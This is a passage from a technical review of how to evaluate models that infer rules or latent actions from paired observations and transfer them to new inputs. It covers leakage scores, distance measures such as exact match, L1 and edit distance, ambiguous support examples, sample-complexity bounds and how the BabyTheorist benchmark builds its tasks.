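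A model whose decoder ignores the code also has a leakage near 0, so the researchers report a second number to show how much the prediction depends on the code. This number is the PSNR with the inferred code minus the PSNR with a randomly chosen code, in decibels. The table gives both numbers for two games, Crafter and Ninja. The researchers train their own model, CLAW, with a penalty if a second predictor can guess the next frame from the code alone. CoMo is another model with continuous codes.

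| Model | Crafter: effect of code | Crafter: leakage | Ninja: effect of code | Ninja: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 9.14 | 0.42 | 5.27 | 0.35 |
| AdaWorld | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.23 |
| CoMo | 7.43 | 0.44 | 7.32 | 0.86 |
| CLAW without penalty | 2.47 | 0.05 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| CLAW | 8.31 | 0.28 | 9.02 | 0.17 |

AdaWorld has a low leakage of 0.01 in Crafter because its code has almost no effect. Replacing the code with a random one raises the squared error by only about 4%. In Ninja, CoMo's code has a strong effect, but it works far better in its original place than anywhere else.

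The leakage score can be positive even when the code contains no part of the next frame, because transitions are grouped by command and the same command can have different effects. In Crafter, the command "up" moves nothing when a wall blocks the player. Ayalew and colleagues found that about 22% of the transitions with almost no visible change had a command other than "do nothing". A code inferred from a blocked step correctly describes no movement but fails when applied in an open field, so it adds to the leakage score.

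### Transfer to a different body

In games and robot recordings, the source and the target usually have similar bodies. Amarnath R tested transfer between animated characters with different bodies, using the action-specific score. This score is 1 if the transferred action predicts the target as well as the target's own action, and 0 if it does no better than wrong actions from the same source. On characters that share a body and differ only in clothing, skin and hair, every trained model scored at least 0.98.

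Much of the apparent success across animal families came from predicting position on the screen. With a fixed camera, an unlearned baseline that shifts the target across the screen by the same amount as the source scored 0.71, while the trained models scored between 0.35 and 0.79. Amarnath R then rendered the animations with a camera that follows the character, so that a model has to predict how the body moves. The baseline fell to 0.26, and the best model scored 0.46 for animal families it had not seen in training and 0.20 for humans. Even within an unseen family, the best model scored only 0.55. The human animations come from motion capture and the animal ones from artists, so the two differ in more than their bodies. Shifting the source action by up to three frames to find the best match raised the best model's score for humans only from 0.20 to 0.28.

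The codes nevertheless contained the type of action. A simple classifier given only the code could identify whether an unseen animal was walking, jumping or falling, with a balanced accuracy of 66% to 86% across the models, compared with 17% by chance. The models encoded that a jump had occurred, but their decoders could not draw the jump on a different body. In one example, applying the code from a deer's jump to a bear produced a blurred bear that stayed on the ground.

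### Does less leakage mean better transfer?

If copying prevents transfer, the model that leaks least should transfer best, and some of the evidence fits this. Lee and colleagues retrained LAPA's latent-action model in four ways, once with standard training and once with each of three remedies, and repeated the frame swap. With standard training, the prediction was 0.7 decibels closer to the substitute arm's frame than to the original arm's. With the remedies, it was 3.2 to 4.0 decibels closer to the original's. They also measured the error in reading the arm's real movement from the code, where an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. The error was 0.42 with standard training and 0.12 to 0.36 with the remedies. The model with the lowest error was also trained to predict real actions, so its improvement is unsurprising, but the other two improved as well.

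*CLAW* shows that low leakage is useful only if the code affects the model's predictions. Without its penalty, the model leaks less in Crafter (0.05 instead of 0.28), but its predictions depend too little on the code. When the researchers used it to plan a sequence of actions toward a goal, it succeeded in 27% of the trials instead of 68%.

The round trips in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* also seem to contradict the expectation. They usually raise the error by a larger percentage for high-capacity codes than for low-capacity ones. With noisy codes on Kinetics, for example, the error rises by 34% at high capacity and 13% at low capacity. The one exception is sparse codes on RECON, a collection of robot navigation videos, where the error rises by 14% at high capacity and 21% at low capacity. Yet in all six comparisons, three on each collection, the high-capacity code has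 the lower error after the round trip. Discrete codes have the smallest relative increases, 3% to 7%, but their predictions are hardly better than those of a model without any code, so the round trip has little accuracy to remove.

This result is weaker than it looks, since the high-capacity codes are ahead after the round trip mainly because they were ahead before it. On Kinetics, the sparse codes lead by 0.07 both before and after, and the noisy codes' lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. Stored traces of video A can also lower the error after a round trip. The cut test rules out a copy of the whole frame, but it shows that the high-capacity codes carry more of a new scene than the others, so part of their lead could come from such traces.

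Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers trained a small network to translate known robot commands into latent actions using only past frames, so nothing from the next frame could enter the code. Both sparse and noisy codes gave the best predictions at an intermediate capacity. Codes that were too restricted lacked information about the movement, and the researchers think high-capacity codes predicted worse because they held too much information about the future. In planning tests with a real robot arm, however, high-capacity codes could do best even when their predictions were worse.

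*FlexLAM* (Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off when translating codes into real actions with few labeled examples. A short code may lack the details that distinguish two actions, while a long one includes other differences between frames, and a few examples are not enough to learn which differences matter. When all the labels came from a single task in a 3D game environment, a model with a fixed code of 64 symbols did worse than random play on one of the other tasks. *FlexLAM* instead uses a variable-length code whose first symbols have to be usable on their own. With the first 16 of 64 symbols, it achieved 95% of the full code's performance. The paper also shows round trips between human hands and robot grippers, but only as pictures and without a check for traces of the source video.

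Amarnath R's study of animated characters allows the most direct comparison, although "leakage" there means how accurately a classifier can tell from the code what kind of body the action came from. With the camera that follows the character, the classifier identified the animal family from a code of 128 numbers in 95% of cases, and the transfer score was 0.11. With a code of 8 numbers and added noise, the classifier was right in 47% of cases, and the transfer score was 0.39. In control experiments, the smaller size raised the transfer score by 0.23 to 0.24, and the noise raised it by only 0.03 to 0.05. Over all 25 runs, leakage and transfer had a correlation of −0.91, but much of this reflects the gap between the 128-number model and the rest. On the synthetic characters, the correlation was only −0.35.

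Among the 8-number models, the least leaky one did not transfer best. The model with the highest transfer score was also trained to align its code with changes in the features of a network pretrained on photographs. It revealed the family in 38% of cases and scored 0.47 in the control experiments. With random weights in place of the pretrained ones, leakage was 36% and the score was 0.40. The two-point difference in leakage is well within the variation between runs, so this comparison mainly shows that models with equal leakage can differ in transfer. The difference in leakage was larger on the synthetic characters, where a model with a penalty similar to CLAW's revealed the body type in 73% of cases and scored 0.30, while the model with the pretrained features revealed it in 81% and scored 0.42.

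The ranking also depends on how transfer is measured. When Amarnath R counts how often the correct action beats every wrong one, the model with the pretrained features has no advantage. On the animal animations, the 128-number code succeeded in 47% of cases. The four 8-number models succeeded in 69% to 71%, although their leakage ranged from 38% to 53%.

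## Measuring the distance between predicted and true outputs

The measure d determines what counts as a good prediction, so it has to suit the kind of output. A grid cell or a digit is either right or wrong, and a tester can reasonably require the whole output to be correct, which is called exact match. A photograph consists of thousands of color values, and a neural network almost never reproduces all of them exactly. Practically every predicted photograph would therefore score zero under exact match, however good it looked, so Baek and colleagues use exact match only for grids and integers.

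### Exact match on grids and integers

Exact match is easy to interpret, but it becomes stricter as outputs get larger. Even if the induced rule is correct, an executor that gets each cell right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, completes a 10 × 10 grid without error 90% of the time. This falls to 79.8% on the 15 × 15 grids of *BabyTheorist*, just below the benchmark's pass mark of 80%, and to 41% on a 30 × 30 grid, the largest size in ARC.

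A grid with one wrong cell and a blank grid both score 0, so the score doesn't show how a rule went wrong. Baek and colleagues had to examine the wrong predictions separately. They found that NEO made the right change to the wrong object in 25.43% of one-step tasks with two objects in which only one should change. In other tasks, the continuous baseline changed a color twice instead of once, and the codebook baseline rotated an object but left out the flip that should have followed.

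Counting the correct cells can make the problem worse. Suppose a GridWorld object fills one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. If a model places it one cell away from its true position, two cells are wrong, the one the object should occupy and the one it does occupy, so the model scores 98%. A model that never moves the object also scores 98%, as does one that puts it in the opposite corner. The number of steps between the predicted and true positions would be more informative, but it works only if the output contains a single object that the tester can locate.

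For integers, the numerical difference can also misrepresent how close a model came to the right rule. When the hidden rule is "multiply by 10", the right answer for 7 is 70. A model that induces ×3, ×3 answers 63, which is only 7 away. A model that induces the right rule but adds a stray digit might answer 170, which is 100 away. Both answers score 0 under exact match. Dividing the answer by the input diagnoses the error better. For 63, the result is 9, which points to ×3, ×3, while 170 is not a multiple of 7, so no sequence of the four primitives could have produced it.

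### Eight edits on small photographs

The image-editing experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color photographs measuring 32 × 32 pixels. Its eight primitives are:

- multiplying the brightness by 1.5 or by 0.5
- rotating the hues by 0.3 in either direction on the color wheel
- flipping the picture left to right or top to bottom
- turning it a quarter turn clockwise
- covering the top-left quarter with a gray square

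The models train on before-and-after pairs made with one or two edits. In a test, the support pair might show a frog before and after brightening and masking, and the model would have to make the same two edits to a picture of a truck.

Baek and colleagues fix the order of the edits so that the same combination does not appear twice, and they discard edits that change a picture too little. This leaves 39 programs of one or two edits. At the smallest training share, which they label 0.33, the models train on 18 programs and the other 21 are held out for testing. Sixteen of these are pairs of edits. The other five are single edits that occur in training only as parts of pairs: the two brightness changes, the two hue changes and the quarter turn. At the middle share, 0.66, the models train on 28 programs and 11 are held out. At a share of 1.00, the models train on all 39, so none are held out.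 A further test uses 231 programs of three or four edits.

The distance is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and true color values, also called the L1 distance:

d(ŷ, y) = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here n is 3,072, since each of the 1,024 pixels has three color values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.12 means the values are off by 0.12 on average, or about 31 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The table gives errors averaged over three training runs, where "self" stands for self-explanation.

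| Share | Model | Familiar: self | Familiar: transfer | Held-out: self | Held-out: transfer | Longer: self | Longer: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Codebook | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.33 | Continuous | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.33 | NEO | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.66 | Codebook | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
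| 0.66 | Continuous | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.66 | NEO | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | Codebook | 0.08 | 0.08 | – | – | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | Continuous | 0.06 | 0.12 | – | – | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | NEO | 0.07 | 0.07 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On held-out and longer programs, NEO's transfer error is 0.05 to 0.10 lower than that of either baseline. The codebook baseline's two errors are almost equal, but only because both rise when it has no symbol for a new combination. The researchers also adjusted the continuous code at test time, using 30 optimization steps to fit the support pair better, but none of its errors changed by more than 0.01.

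The continuous baseline's loss from the support pair to the query pair looks small on photographs, unlike on grids. With familiar programs at the smallest share, its exact-match score in GridWorld falls from 0.975 on the support pair to 0.001 on the query pair. On photographs, its error rises only from 0.05 to 0.08.

Part of the contrast comes from the measure, because a wrong picture can still have many color values close to the right ones. But the model may also copy less with photographs. Its code has 16 numbers in both domains, which is ample for a position on a grid but very little for a photograph. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the same predictions with both measures.

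At the two larger training shares, the continuous baseline's error about doubles, from 0.06 on the support to 0.12 or 0.13 on the query. The familiar programs in the test differ between shares, and the researchers set the penalty on the information in the code ten times higher at the two larger shares, so these results don't show that more training programs made the baseline worse.

### Rescaling by the unchanged input

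The errors are easier to compare after dividing them by the error of the unchanged input, which was 0.212 on held-out combinations and 0.271 on longer edits. If d₀ is this error, a rescaled score is:

score = 1 − d / d₀

A perfect prediction scores 1, an unchanged input scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Baek and colleagues do not rescale their results, but their published figures are enough for the calculation. At the smallest training share:

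```
Held-out combinations (d₀ = 0.212)
    NEO               1 − 0.12 / 0.212 ≈ 0.43
    both baselines    1 − 0.17 / 0.212 ≈ 0.20

Longer edits (d₀ = 0.271)
    NEO               1 − 0.13 / 0.271 ≈ 0.52
    both baselines    1 − 0.19 / 0.271 ≈ 0.30
```

On held-out combinations, NEO removes a little under half of the error that results from returning the input unchanged, and the baselines remove a fifth. NEO's raw error is slightly higher on longer edits than on held-out combinations, but its rescaled score is better because longer edits change the pictures more and leave more error to remove.

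These scores are less precise than they look. The published errors have only two decimals, so an error of 0.12 could be anywhere from 0.115 to 0.125, which gives scores from 0.46 down to 0.41. The unchanged-input error is a larger source of uncertainty, because the paper gives only one value for it even though the held-out programs differ between the training shares. If the true value at the smallest share were 0.19, NEO would score 0.37 and the baselines 0.11. If it were 0.23, they would score 0.48 and 0.26. NEO stays ahead in both cases, but its relative lead is uncertain.

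Zero error is also an unrealistic target, because all the models produce images with the same pretrained decoder. It has to reconstruct 3,072 color values from 256 numbers, so some error from blur is probably unavoidable even when the rule is right. The paper does not report this minimum error, but it can't be much above 0.05 on familiar programs, since one model achieves 0.05 there. If the minimum on held-out programs were also 0.05, NEO would have removed 57% of the avoidable error and the baselines 26%.

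### What a pixel average hides

Averaging the error over all pixels favors models that leave most of the picture alone. The gray square, for example, changes only a quarter of the pixels. If the original colors there differ from gray by 0.2 on average, a model that returns the picture unchanged has an error of 0.05, as low as the best figure in the table. Discarding edits that change too little removes the most extreme cases, but the average still favors these models on the remaining edits.

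A pixel average also fails to penalize a prediction that blends two possible answers. Suppose that a color value should be 0.2 under one rule and 0.8 under another, and that a model assigns the two rules equal probability. If it predicts either value, it will be right half the time, and its expected absolute error is 0.3. If it predicts 0.5, which is wrong under both rules, its expected absolute error is also 0.3. With squared error, 0.5 is the best prediction, with an expected error of 0.09 instead of 0.18.

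A harmless difference can produce a large error. If a picture of fine black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the error is the largest possible. LPIPS, the feature-based error that *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* reports for video, is less sensitive to small shifts.

One way around these problems is to find which edit a picture matches best. Baek and colleagues do this to interpret NEO's learned primitives. They apply a primitive to test pictures, compare the output with that of every true edit, and choose the edit with the lowest error. Some edit always comes closest, even if the primitive does almost nothing, so they include the unchanged picture as an option. At the middle training share, NEO had a matching primitive for each of the three edits that never occur alone in training. At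 the smallest share, where five edits never occur alone, they report three distinct primitives.

The same comparison would work for transfer. A tester could apply all 39 programs to the query input and check whether the model's prediction is closest to the true program's result. This test would count a slightly blurred but correct edit as right and an unchanged picture as wrong. If a wrong program's result were closest, that program would also indicate how the rule had failed, for example by leaving out the second edit.

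### Edit distance and overlap for strings

When the output is text, such as a translation, there are many more measures to choose from. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) applies several of them to translations into invented languages. The prompts explained the rules of each language, so the study tests whether language models can follow a rule, not whether they can induce one, but scoring the output poses the same problem.

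In one of these languages, the words consist of digits. A cat is 8, a father is 7 and a mother is 75, and a 0 separates words. An exclamation mark means happy, and a hash sign means sad. The sentences "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." become:

```
354075608095!-3408607095#-
```

The *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Leaving out the 5 in 75 changes "mother" to "father", at a distance of only 1. Swapping the exclamation mark and the hash sign makes the cat sad and the father happy, at a distance of 2. A translation with every word right but spaces instead of zeros has a distance of 6, the worst of the three, even though it breaks one rule of the language and preserves the meaning.

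Other measures compare pieces of the strings. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of distinct pieces that occur in both strings by the number that occur in either. If the pieces are single characters, exchanging the two signs has no effect, and the wrong translation gets a perfect 1. *Cosine similarity* of character n-grams compares how often each short run of characters occurs. It reflects the order within each run but not where the run appears, so exchanging the two whole sentences would lower it only slightly.

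A low similarity can still be informative if there is a baseline. Zimmerman and colleagues ran each model 50 times and compared the outputs with random strings. In the digit language, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with step-by-step reasoning had a median cosine similarity of 0.65, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o had 0.06. GPT-4o's outputs were still closer to the answer than random strings. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 both had a median of 0, and their outputs were no closer to the answer than random strings drawn from a selected set of characters.

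Raw edit distance can mostly measure the length of the output. The answer in the digit language has 26 characters, but Llama 3's average distance from it was 731.64, the maximum among the models. Llama sometimes kept repeating itself instead of stopping, and each extra character adds one deletion. Dividing each distance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 would have made the other models look almost equal, since distances of 5 and 50 would give scores of 0.99 and 0.93. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic scale. With a common formula, 1 − log(1 + d) / log(1 + 731.64), the same distances give scores of 0.73 and 0.40.

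Both scales depend on the worst model in the comparison, so removing Llama would change every other model's score. The same is true of a chart in the study that sets the best model to 1 and the worst to 0 on each measure. On that chart, even a tiny difference between two models could appear as a difference of 1. Rescaling by the unchanged input avoids these problems because d₀ depends only on the test tasks.

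Even exact match requires decisions when the output is text. Zimmerman and colleagues ignored capitals, punctuation and spaces for an invented language that uses letters, but they could not do this for the digit language, where removing punctuation would erase the difference between happy and sad. For both languages, they counted an output as a match if it contained the answer anywhere. They also note that their answer keys may not be the only correct translations, so a valid alternative could count as an error. Exact match has the same problem with logic clauses, which can look different but be equivalent.

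### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a transfer score should name the distance measure and state whether higher or lower is better, because the direction is not always obvious, even within a single study. Zimmerman and colleagues used four standard measures of translation quality. A perfect translation scores 100 on BLEU and chrF, 99.6 on METEOR, and 0 on TER, which counts the edits needed to correct a translation. To average the four, they had to replace TER with 100 − TER.

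A score also needs a baseline on the same tasks, such as the unchanged input for pictures or random strings for text. Graded measures like pixel error need a threshold too, because an average does not show how many predictions were good. Suppose one model has an error of 0.12 on every picture, and another has 0.02 on half of the pictures and 0.22 on the other half. Both average 0.12. If an error below 0.05 counts as a success, the first model solves none of the tasks and the second solves half. With a threshold of 0.15, the first solves all of them and the second still solves half.

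The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the query scores, or show results for several thresholds. A threshold also lets the tester sort the tasks into the four outcomes of the two-step test. For the held-out edits at the smallest training share, the published results give NEO's distance measure, its direction, an average of 0.12, and an error of 0.212 for the unchanged input. They do not give the share of pictures below any error threshold, so NEO could be slightly wrong on most of the 21 programs or badly wrong on a few.

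## Choosing the new inputs and ruling out ambiguous examples

A query's input always differs from the support input, but the rule behind it may have appeared in training. A network trained on many pairs in which an object moves up one cell can solve another "move up" task by retrieving a stored rule. If no training pair moved an object up and then right, the network has to build that rule during the test. Researchers call both kinds of task "unseen", so a transfer score is hard to interpret unless they state which kind they used.

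### Familiar, recombined and longer rules

The benchmark in *Learning to Theorize* measures the two cases separately. Baek and colleagues use three test sets:

- The *in-distribution* test applies the training programs to new inputs.
- The *compositional* test uses programs of the same lengths that the researchers kept out of training.
- The *length* test uses programs longer than any in training. GridWorld goes from one to three moves in training to four to eight in the test, and arithmetic from one to three multiplications to four to six.

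The *training share* α controls how many of the short programs go into training. Some programs, called *anchors*, always go in, so that training covers the whole range of changes at least coarsely. In GridWorld, the anchors are the four triple moves, such as three cells up. The researchers then sample a share α of the other 20 programs. The table shows the result at α = 0.33, with U, D, L and R for up, down, left and right. Since LU and UL end in the same cell, each of the 24 possible changes in position appears only once.

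| | One move | Two moves | Three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (11) | U | DD, LU, DL, DR | UUU, DDD, LLL, RRR, DDL, DRR |
| Held out (13) | L, R, D | LL, RR, UU, RU | LLU, LUU, DLL, RUU, DDR, RRU |

The paper prints RRL where the table has LUU. RRL is probably a misprint, because it has the same effect as R, which is already on the list, and without the correction LUU would be the only one of the 24 changes missing. The lists for α = 0.66 have a similar problem, with DDR in both the training and held-out sets and DDL in neither.

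The anchors are added to the sample, so the network trains on a larger share of the programs than α indicates. At α = 0.33 it trains on 11 of 24 programs (46%), and at α = 0.66 it trains on 18 (75%).

At the smallest share, U is the only primitive that occurs alone, but the others can be worked out from the training programs. Removing U from LU leaves L, removing L from DL leaves D, and removing D from DR leaves R. In arithmetic, ×3 and ×5 never occur alone at this share, but the training programs include ×2 and ×6, which together imply ×3, and ×7 and ×35, which imply ×5.

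A network could get a perfect in-distribution score without breaking the moves into parts this way, by storing the 11 training moves as 11 unrelated rules. The codebook baseline behaves much like this, transferring almost perfectly on the training programs but not at all on the held-out ones.

A longer program can express the same rule as a shorter one. Of the 256 possible sequences of four GridWorld moves, only 60 take the object four cells away. In the rest, some moves cancel out, as when moving up, left, down, left has the same effect as moving left twice. A length test made of such sequences would largely repeat the short programs. The results suggest that the researchers left them out. When the codebook baseline trains on all 24 short programs, it solves 92% of the in-distribution queries but none in the length test. If the length test had included programs with short equivalents, the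 baseline should have solved most of them. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because none of its multiplications undoes another.

### One example, several rules

A rule can be wrong even when nothing in it is copied from the answer, as "add 54" is for 6 → 60. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract puzzles, gives the example of [5, 6] becoming [10, 12]. Both "double each element" and "multiply the first element by 2, then the second by 2" fit. These rules give the same result for every list of two numbers, so only a longer list could distinguish them.

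Ambiguity affects a transfer score only if the rules that fit the examples give different answers on the new input. If they give the same answer, a model can get it right with an unintended rule. In one ARC-style puzzle, Beger and colleagues found that the rule "delete the most frequent color" fit only because gray happened to be the most frequent color in every example.

The same problem arises in programming by example, where software searches for a program that fits sample inputs and outputs. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, calls ambiguity the main obstacle in this field. The software can pick the simplest program that fits, search in a restricted language, or ask the user about an input on which the remaining programs disagree. A benchmark designer can also choose examples that avoid the problem.

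*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a benchmark of text games, takes this approach. In one type of rule, each of two attributes controls a different property of the outcome, such as its size or color. Suppose a ranger appears only with a prophet, and the outcome is large and red. The ranger could be responsible for "large", "red", or neither. The demonstrations therefore have to include pairs in which one attribute changes while the other stays the same.

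In another type of rule, each attribute has a hidden value and the outcome is the sum of these values. Suppose a ranger and a prophet give 5, and a knight and a berserker give 7. The sum for a ranger and a berserker could be anything. If a third demonstration shows that a knight and a prophet give 6, the sum for a ranger and a berserker has to be 5 + 7 − 6 = 6.

The benchmark also chooses its queries to catch particular mistakes. Some rules have an exception that overrides the usual outcome. The demonstrations never show the exception for one class of character, but the test includes that class both with and without it. A model that has stored only the demonstrated combinations has no answer when the exception is present, and a model that applies the exception to the whole class fails when it is absent.

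### How many examples are enough

Learning theory has a standard answer when the set of candidate rules, H, contains a finite number of rules, |H|. UW-Madison's *Introduction to Learning Theory Part 2* defines the *version space* as the rules in H that fit all the examples so far. The goal is a version space with no bad rules, meaning rules that give the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

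Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, gives a short proof. A random example fails to expose a given bad rule with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples all fail to expose it with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so adding up their probabilities gives:

```
P(some bad rule fits all m examples) ≤ |H|(1 − ε)^m ≤ |H|e^(−εm)
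```

To keep this probability below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to have

```
m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H| / δ)
```

For 24 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 10 × ln 480, or 61.7, so 62 examples are enough. Using (1 − ε)^m directly instead of the exponential gives 59.

GridWorld also has 24 rules, yet one example is enough to identify the right one. Two different moves from the same cell always end in different cells, so a wrong rule is wrong on every input and the first example rules it out. The same is true of multiplication, as long as the input isn't zero. The bound is so much higher because it allows for wrong rules that are right 90% of the time, and GridWorld has none. According to UW-Madison's slides, such bounds usually describe the worst case and are generally not tight.

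This argument doesn't account for the walls. The paper's description of GridWorld does not specify what happens at the edge. If an object stopped there, RR and RRR would have the same effect from any of the last three columns. With random starting positions, one example would fail to distinguish the two rules 30% of the time, two examples 9%, and three about 3%.

Many examples are needed when a wrong rule usually gives the right output, which is common if the output has only two possible values. In the train puzzles, a wrong rule might give the right direction for 90% of trains. The probability that it would fit all of 28 random examples is just over 5%.

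More examples also leave fewer rules that fit them all. *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests language models on arithmetic with altered rules, found that models inferred the true rule less often when given more examples. The paper's explanation is that when fewer rules fit, a model is less likely to hit the right one by chance.

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the same distribution as the queries, and that the hidden rule is in H. Someone who can choose the examples usually needs far fewer. Socrates, a tool described in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), looks for a situation in which the candidate programs disagree. If the programs edit photographs of people, it might describe a picture in which Alice is not smiling but someone else is, and ask the user a multiple-choice question about the result. A benchmark designer who knows the hidden rule could use the same kind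 of search to pick support pairs, or queries on which a plausible wrong rule would fail.

### How BabyTheorist builds its tasks

BabyTheorist needs such precautions more than GridWorld does, because its programs also have to select an object. There are eight forms of selector:

- all objects
- objects of a given color
- hollow objects
- the topmost, bottommost, leftmost or rightmost object (four forms)
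- an object's number in a fixed order

If the only red object in a scene is also the topmost one, a single example cannot show which property the program used.

Baek and colleagues therefore start each test task with two support pairs. They check whether all the selection rules that explain these pairs give the same output for the query. If not, they add more pairs, up to a maximum of five. Several selection rules may still fit the pairs, and these may differ on other queries as long as they agree on this one.

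The researchers also filter out programs that have a shorter equivalent. The first part of the filter checks the program itself, rejecting steps that cancel out, such as right and then left, and programs that change several objects one by one when a single selector could pick them all. The second part constrains the scene because, for example, rotating a symmetrical object may change nothing visible, and aligning one object with another may look like an ordinary move. Without this filter, a task labeled as having four steps could be as easy as one with two. The shorter program might also give a different output on the query, and a learner that prefers simple explanations would then be marked wrong.

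To test the filter, the researchers wrote a separate search program that tries every shorter program on a scene. They ran it on 4,000 accepted tasks from the fourth level of the hardest mode, with 1,000 tasks for each program length from one to four steps. It found shortcuts in 18 tasks (0.45%): none of the one-step tasks, 2 of the two-step tasks, 3 of the three-step tasks and 13 (1.3%) of the four-step tasks.

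Many of the benchmark's programs are longer than four steps. According to the published sampling formula, only about 45% of programs at the fourth level, and about 5% at the eighth, have four steps or fewer before filtering. Searching longer programs takes much more computation, because this mode nominally has 216 choices per step, which gives about 10 million three-step programs and over 2 billion four-step ones. The shortcut rate among the longer programs is unknown, but its increase from two to four steps suggests it could be higher.

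The curriculum has eight levels, and most programs get longer from one level to the next. Before training on each level, the learner takes an *entry test*. If it solves at least 80% of the tasks, it skips that level's 250,000 training observations and moves on. Otherwise, it trains on them and takes the test afterward.

In the simplest mode, the test after training mostly checks familiar rules on new inputs. Only 72 programs with one or two steps are possible, and they make up about 80% of the first level, so a learner will have encountered nearly all of them after 250,000 observations. The entry test for the second level is more demanding because three-step programs rise from 9% to 41% of the total, and a learner that can handle only one or two steps would score about 39%. However, the two levels are not cleanly split by program length, because the first already includes a few programs with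 up to ten steps.

In two of the four modes, the second, fourth and sixth levels each introduce a new primitive. At the second level, the new primitive appears in more than 40% of the programs. A learner has never seen this primitive in training, so it can pass that level's entry test only by working out what the primitive does from the support pairs.

### The upper object or the rightmost one?

In Multi-A mode, scenes contain two objects, and the hidden program selects an object only by its number. The numbers run from top to bottom of the grid and, within a row, from left to right. In one task, the program changed the first object, which was also the rightmost object in both support pairs. In the query, the first object was not the rightmost, and NEO changed the rightmost object instead.

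"Change the rightmost object" fits both support pairs, but no program in Multi-A uses this selector. The task had only two support pairs, so the ambiguity check apparently covered only the selectors that the mode allows. With those selectors, the first pair already determines the object's number, so a third pair would never be needed.

Baek and colleagues see the error as a sign that a learner has to acquire the environment's conventions for selecting objects. On this reading, NEO could have learned those conventions during training but didn't. The benchmark is supposed to test what a learner has picked up from its observations, and the task would not be ambiguous to someone who knew the convention.

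However, the training data probably could not teach this convention. With two objects, the first in the scan is the upper one, or the left one if both are at the same height. When one of them changes, it is either the upper or the lower one, and usually also the left or the right one, so almost every such training pair fits a rule about height and a rule about left and right equally well. Two pairs with the same hidden rule could show which kind of rule applies, but the training data never indicate which pairs share a rule. On this reading, the task has two defensible answers, and the benchmark accepts only one.

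A rough calculation suggests that about a quarter of the Multi-A tasks in which one object changes are ambiguous. If the objects are placed at random, ignoring ties, the upper object is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In half of all tasks, it is on the same side in both support pairs, so a left-right rule fits both. In half of those tasks, that rule picks the wrong object in the query. The estimate is close to NEO's rate of wrong-object errors, but the match may be a coincidence, because nobody has shown that the errors occur in these tasks.

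Ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of the errors. Multi-B's vocabulary includes left-right rules, so the check should cover them, yet NEO still changes the wrong object in 15% of comparable tasks. Multi-B has three objects and is harder in other ways, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The researchers also point out that you can't tell from the output whether NEO inferred the wrong selection rule or applied the right one to the wrong object.

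Repeating the ambiguity check on the Multi-A tasks with all eight forms of selector could settle the question. The benchmark would be the main cause of the errors if they were concentrated in the tasks with more than one possible answer, and NEO would be the cause if they were just as common in the other tasks.

### Choosing a procedure with a second example

Another example can also help a learner choose among rules it has already found. Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp (2026) studied this in *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures*, using single steps from worked mathematics problems. "Self-explanation" in the title has its psychological meaning and does not refer to the score.

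In one example, c² = 5² + 12² becomes c² = 25 + 144. The 25 could come from 5², from 5 × 5, or from the square of −5, a number that doesn't appear in the problem. The learner in this study is a symbolic search program that uses five arithmetic operations and the whole numbers from −10 to 10. It derives each changed number by applying one operation to two numbers, at least one of which must appear in the original expression.

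The program first matches the corresponding parts of the two expressions. Since 25 takes the place of 5², it tries that calculation first, then numbers and operations farther away. Across 70 steps with 120 changed numbers, the first explanation it found that produced the right number was the intended one in 104 cases, compared with a median of 32 when it tried calculations in random order. Random order also produced about 576 unintended explanations before the intended ones, compared with 34 for the guided search. When several numbers change at once, any explanation of one can be combined with any explanation of another, so the ambiguity multiplies. For complete steps, the random search went through 81,116 unintended combinations and the guided search went through 133.

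The transfer test used 16 types of problem. For each type, the program received one demonstration and then two new instances with different numbers. Its first-choice procedure solved 28 of the 32 new instances, including the second instance in 14 of the 16 types. The researchers then took the highest-ranked candidate procedure from the demonstration that also solved the first new instance, and applied it unchanged to the second. This worked for all 16 types. The chosen candidate was always among the top three on the original list, so the earlier failures came from choosing the wrong candidate.

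The first instance then becomes another support pair, so only the second is still a fair query. The improvement from 14 to 16 comes from two types of problem, and the 95% Wilson interval for 16 out of 16 is 81% to 100%.

The researchers also told the program which role each number played in each new instance. For example, the derivative of 4x⁶ is 24x⁵, which suggests the procedure "multiply the coefficient by the exponent, then lower the exponent by 1". For a new problem, the program was told which number was the coefficient and which was the exponent. The test therefore shows that it could choose the right calculation, but not that it could find the numbers to use in it. By contrast, in BabyTheorist's scenes with several objects, the learner has to work out for itself which object to change.

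## What models that learn rules from paired observations achieve

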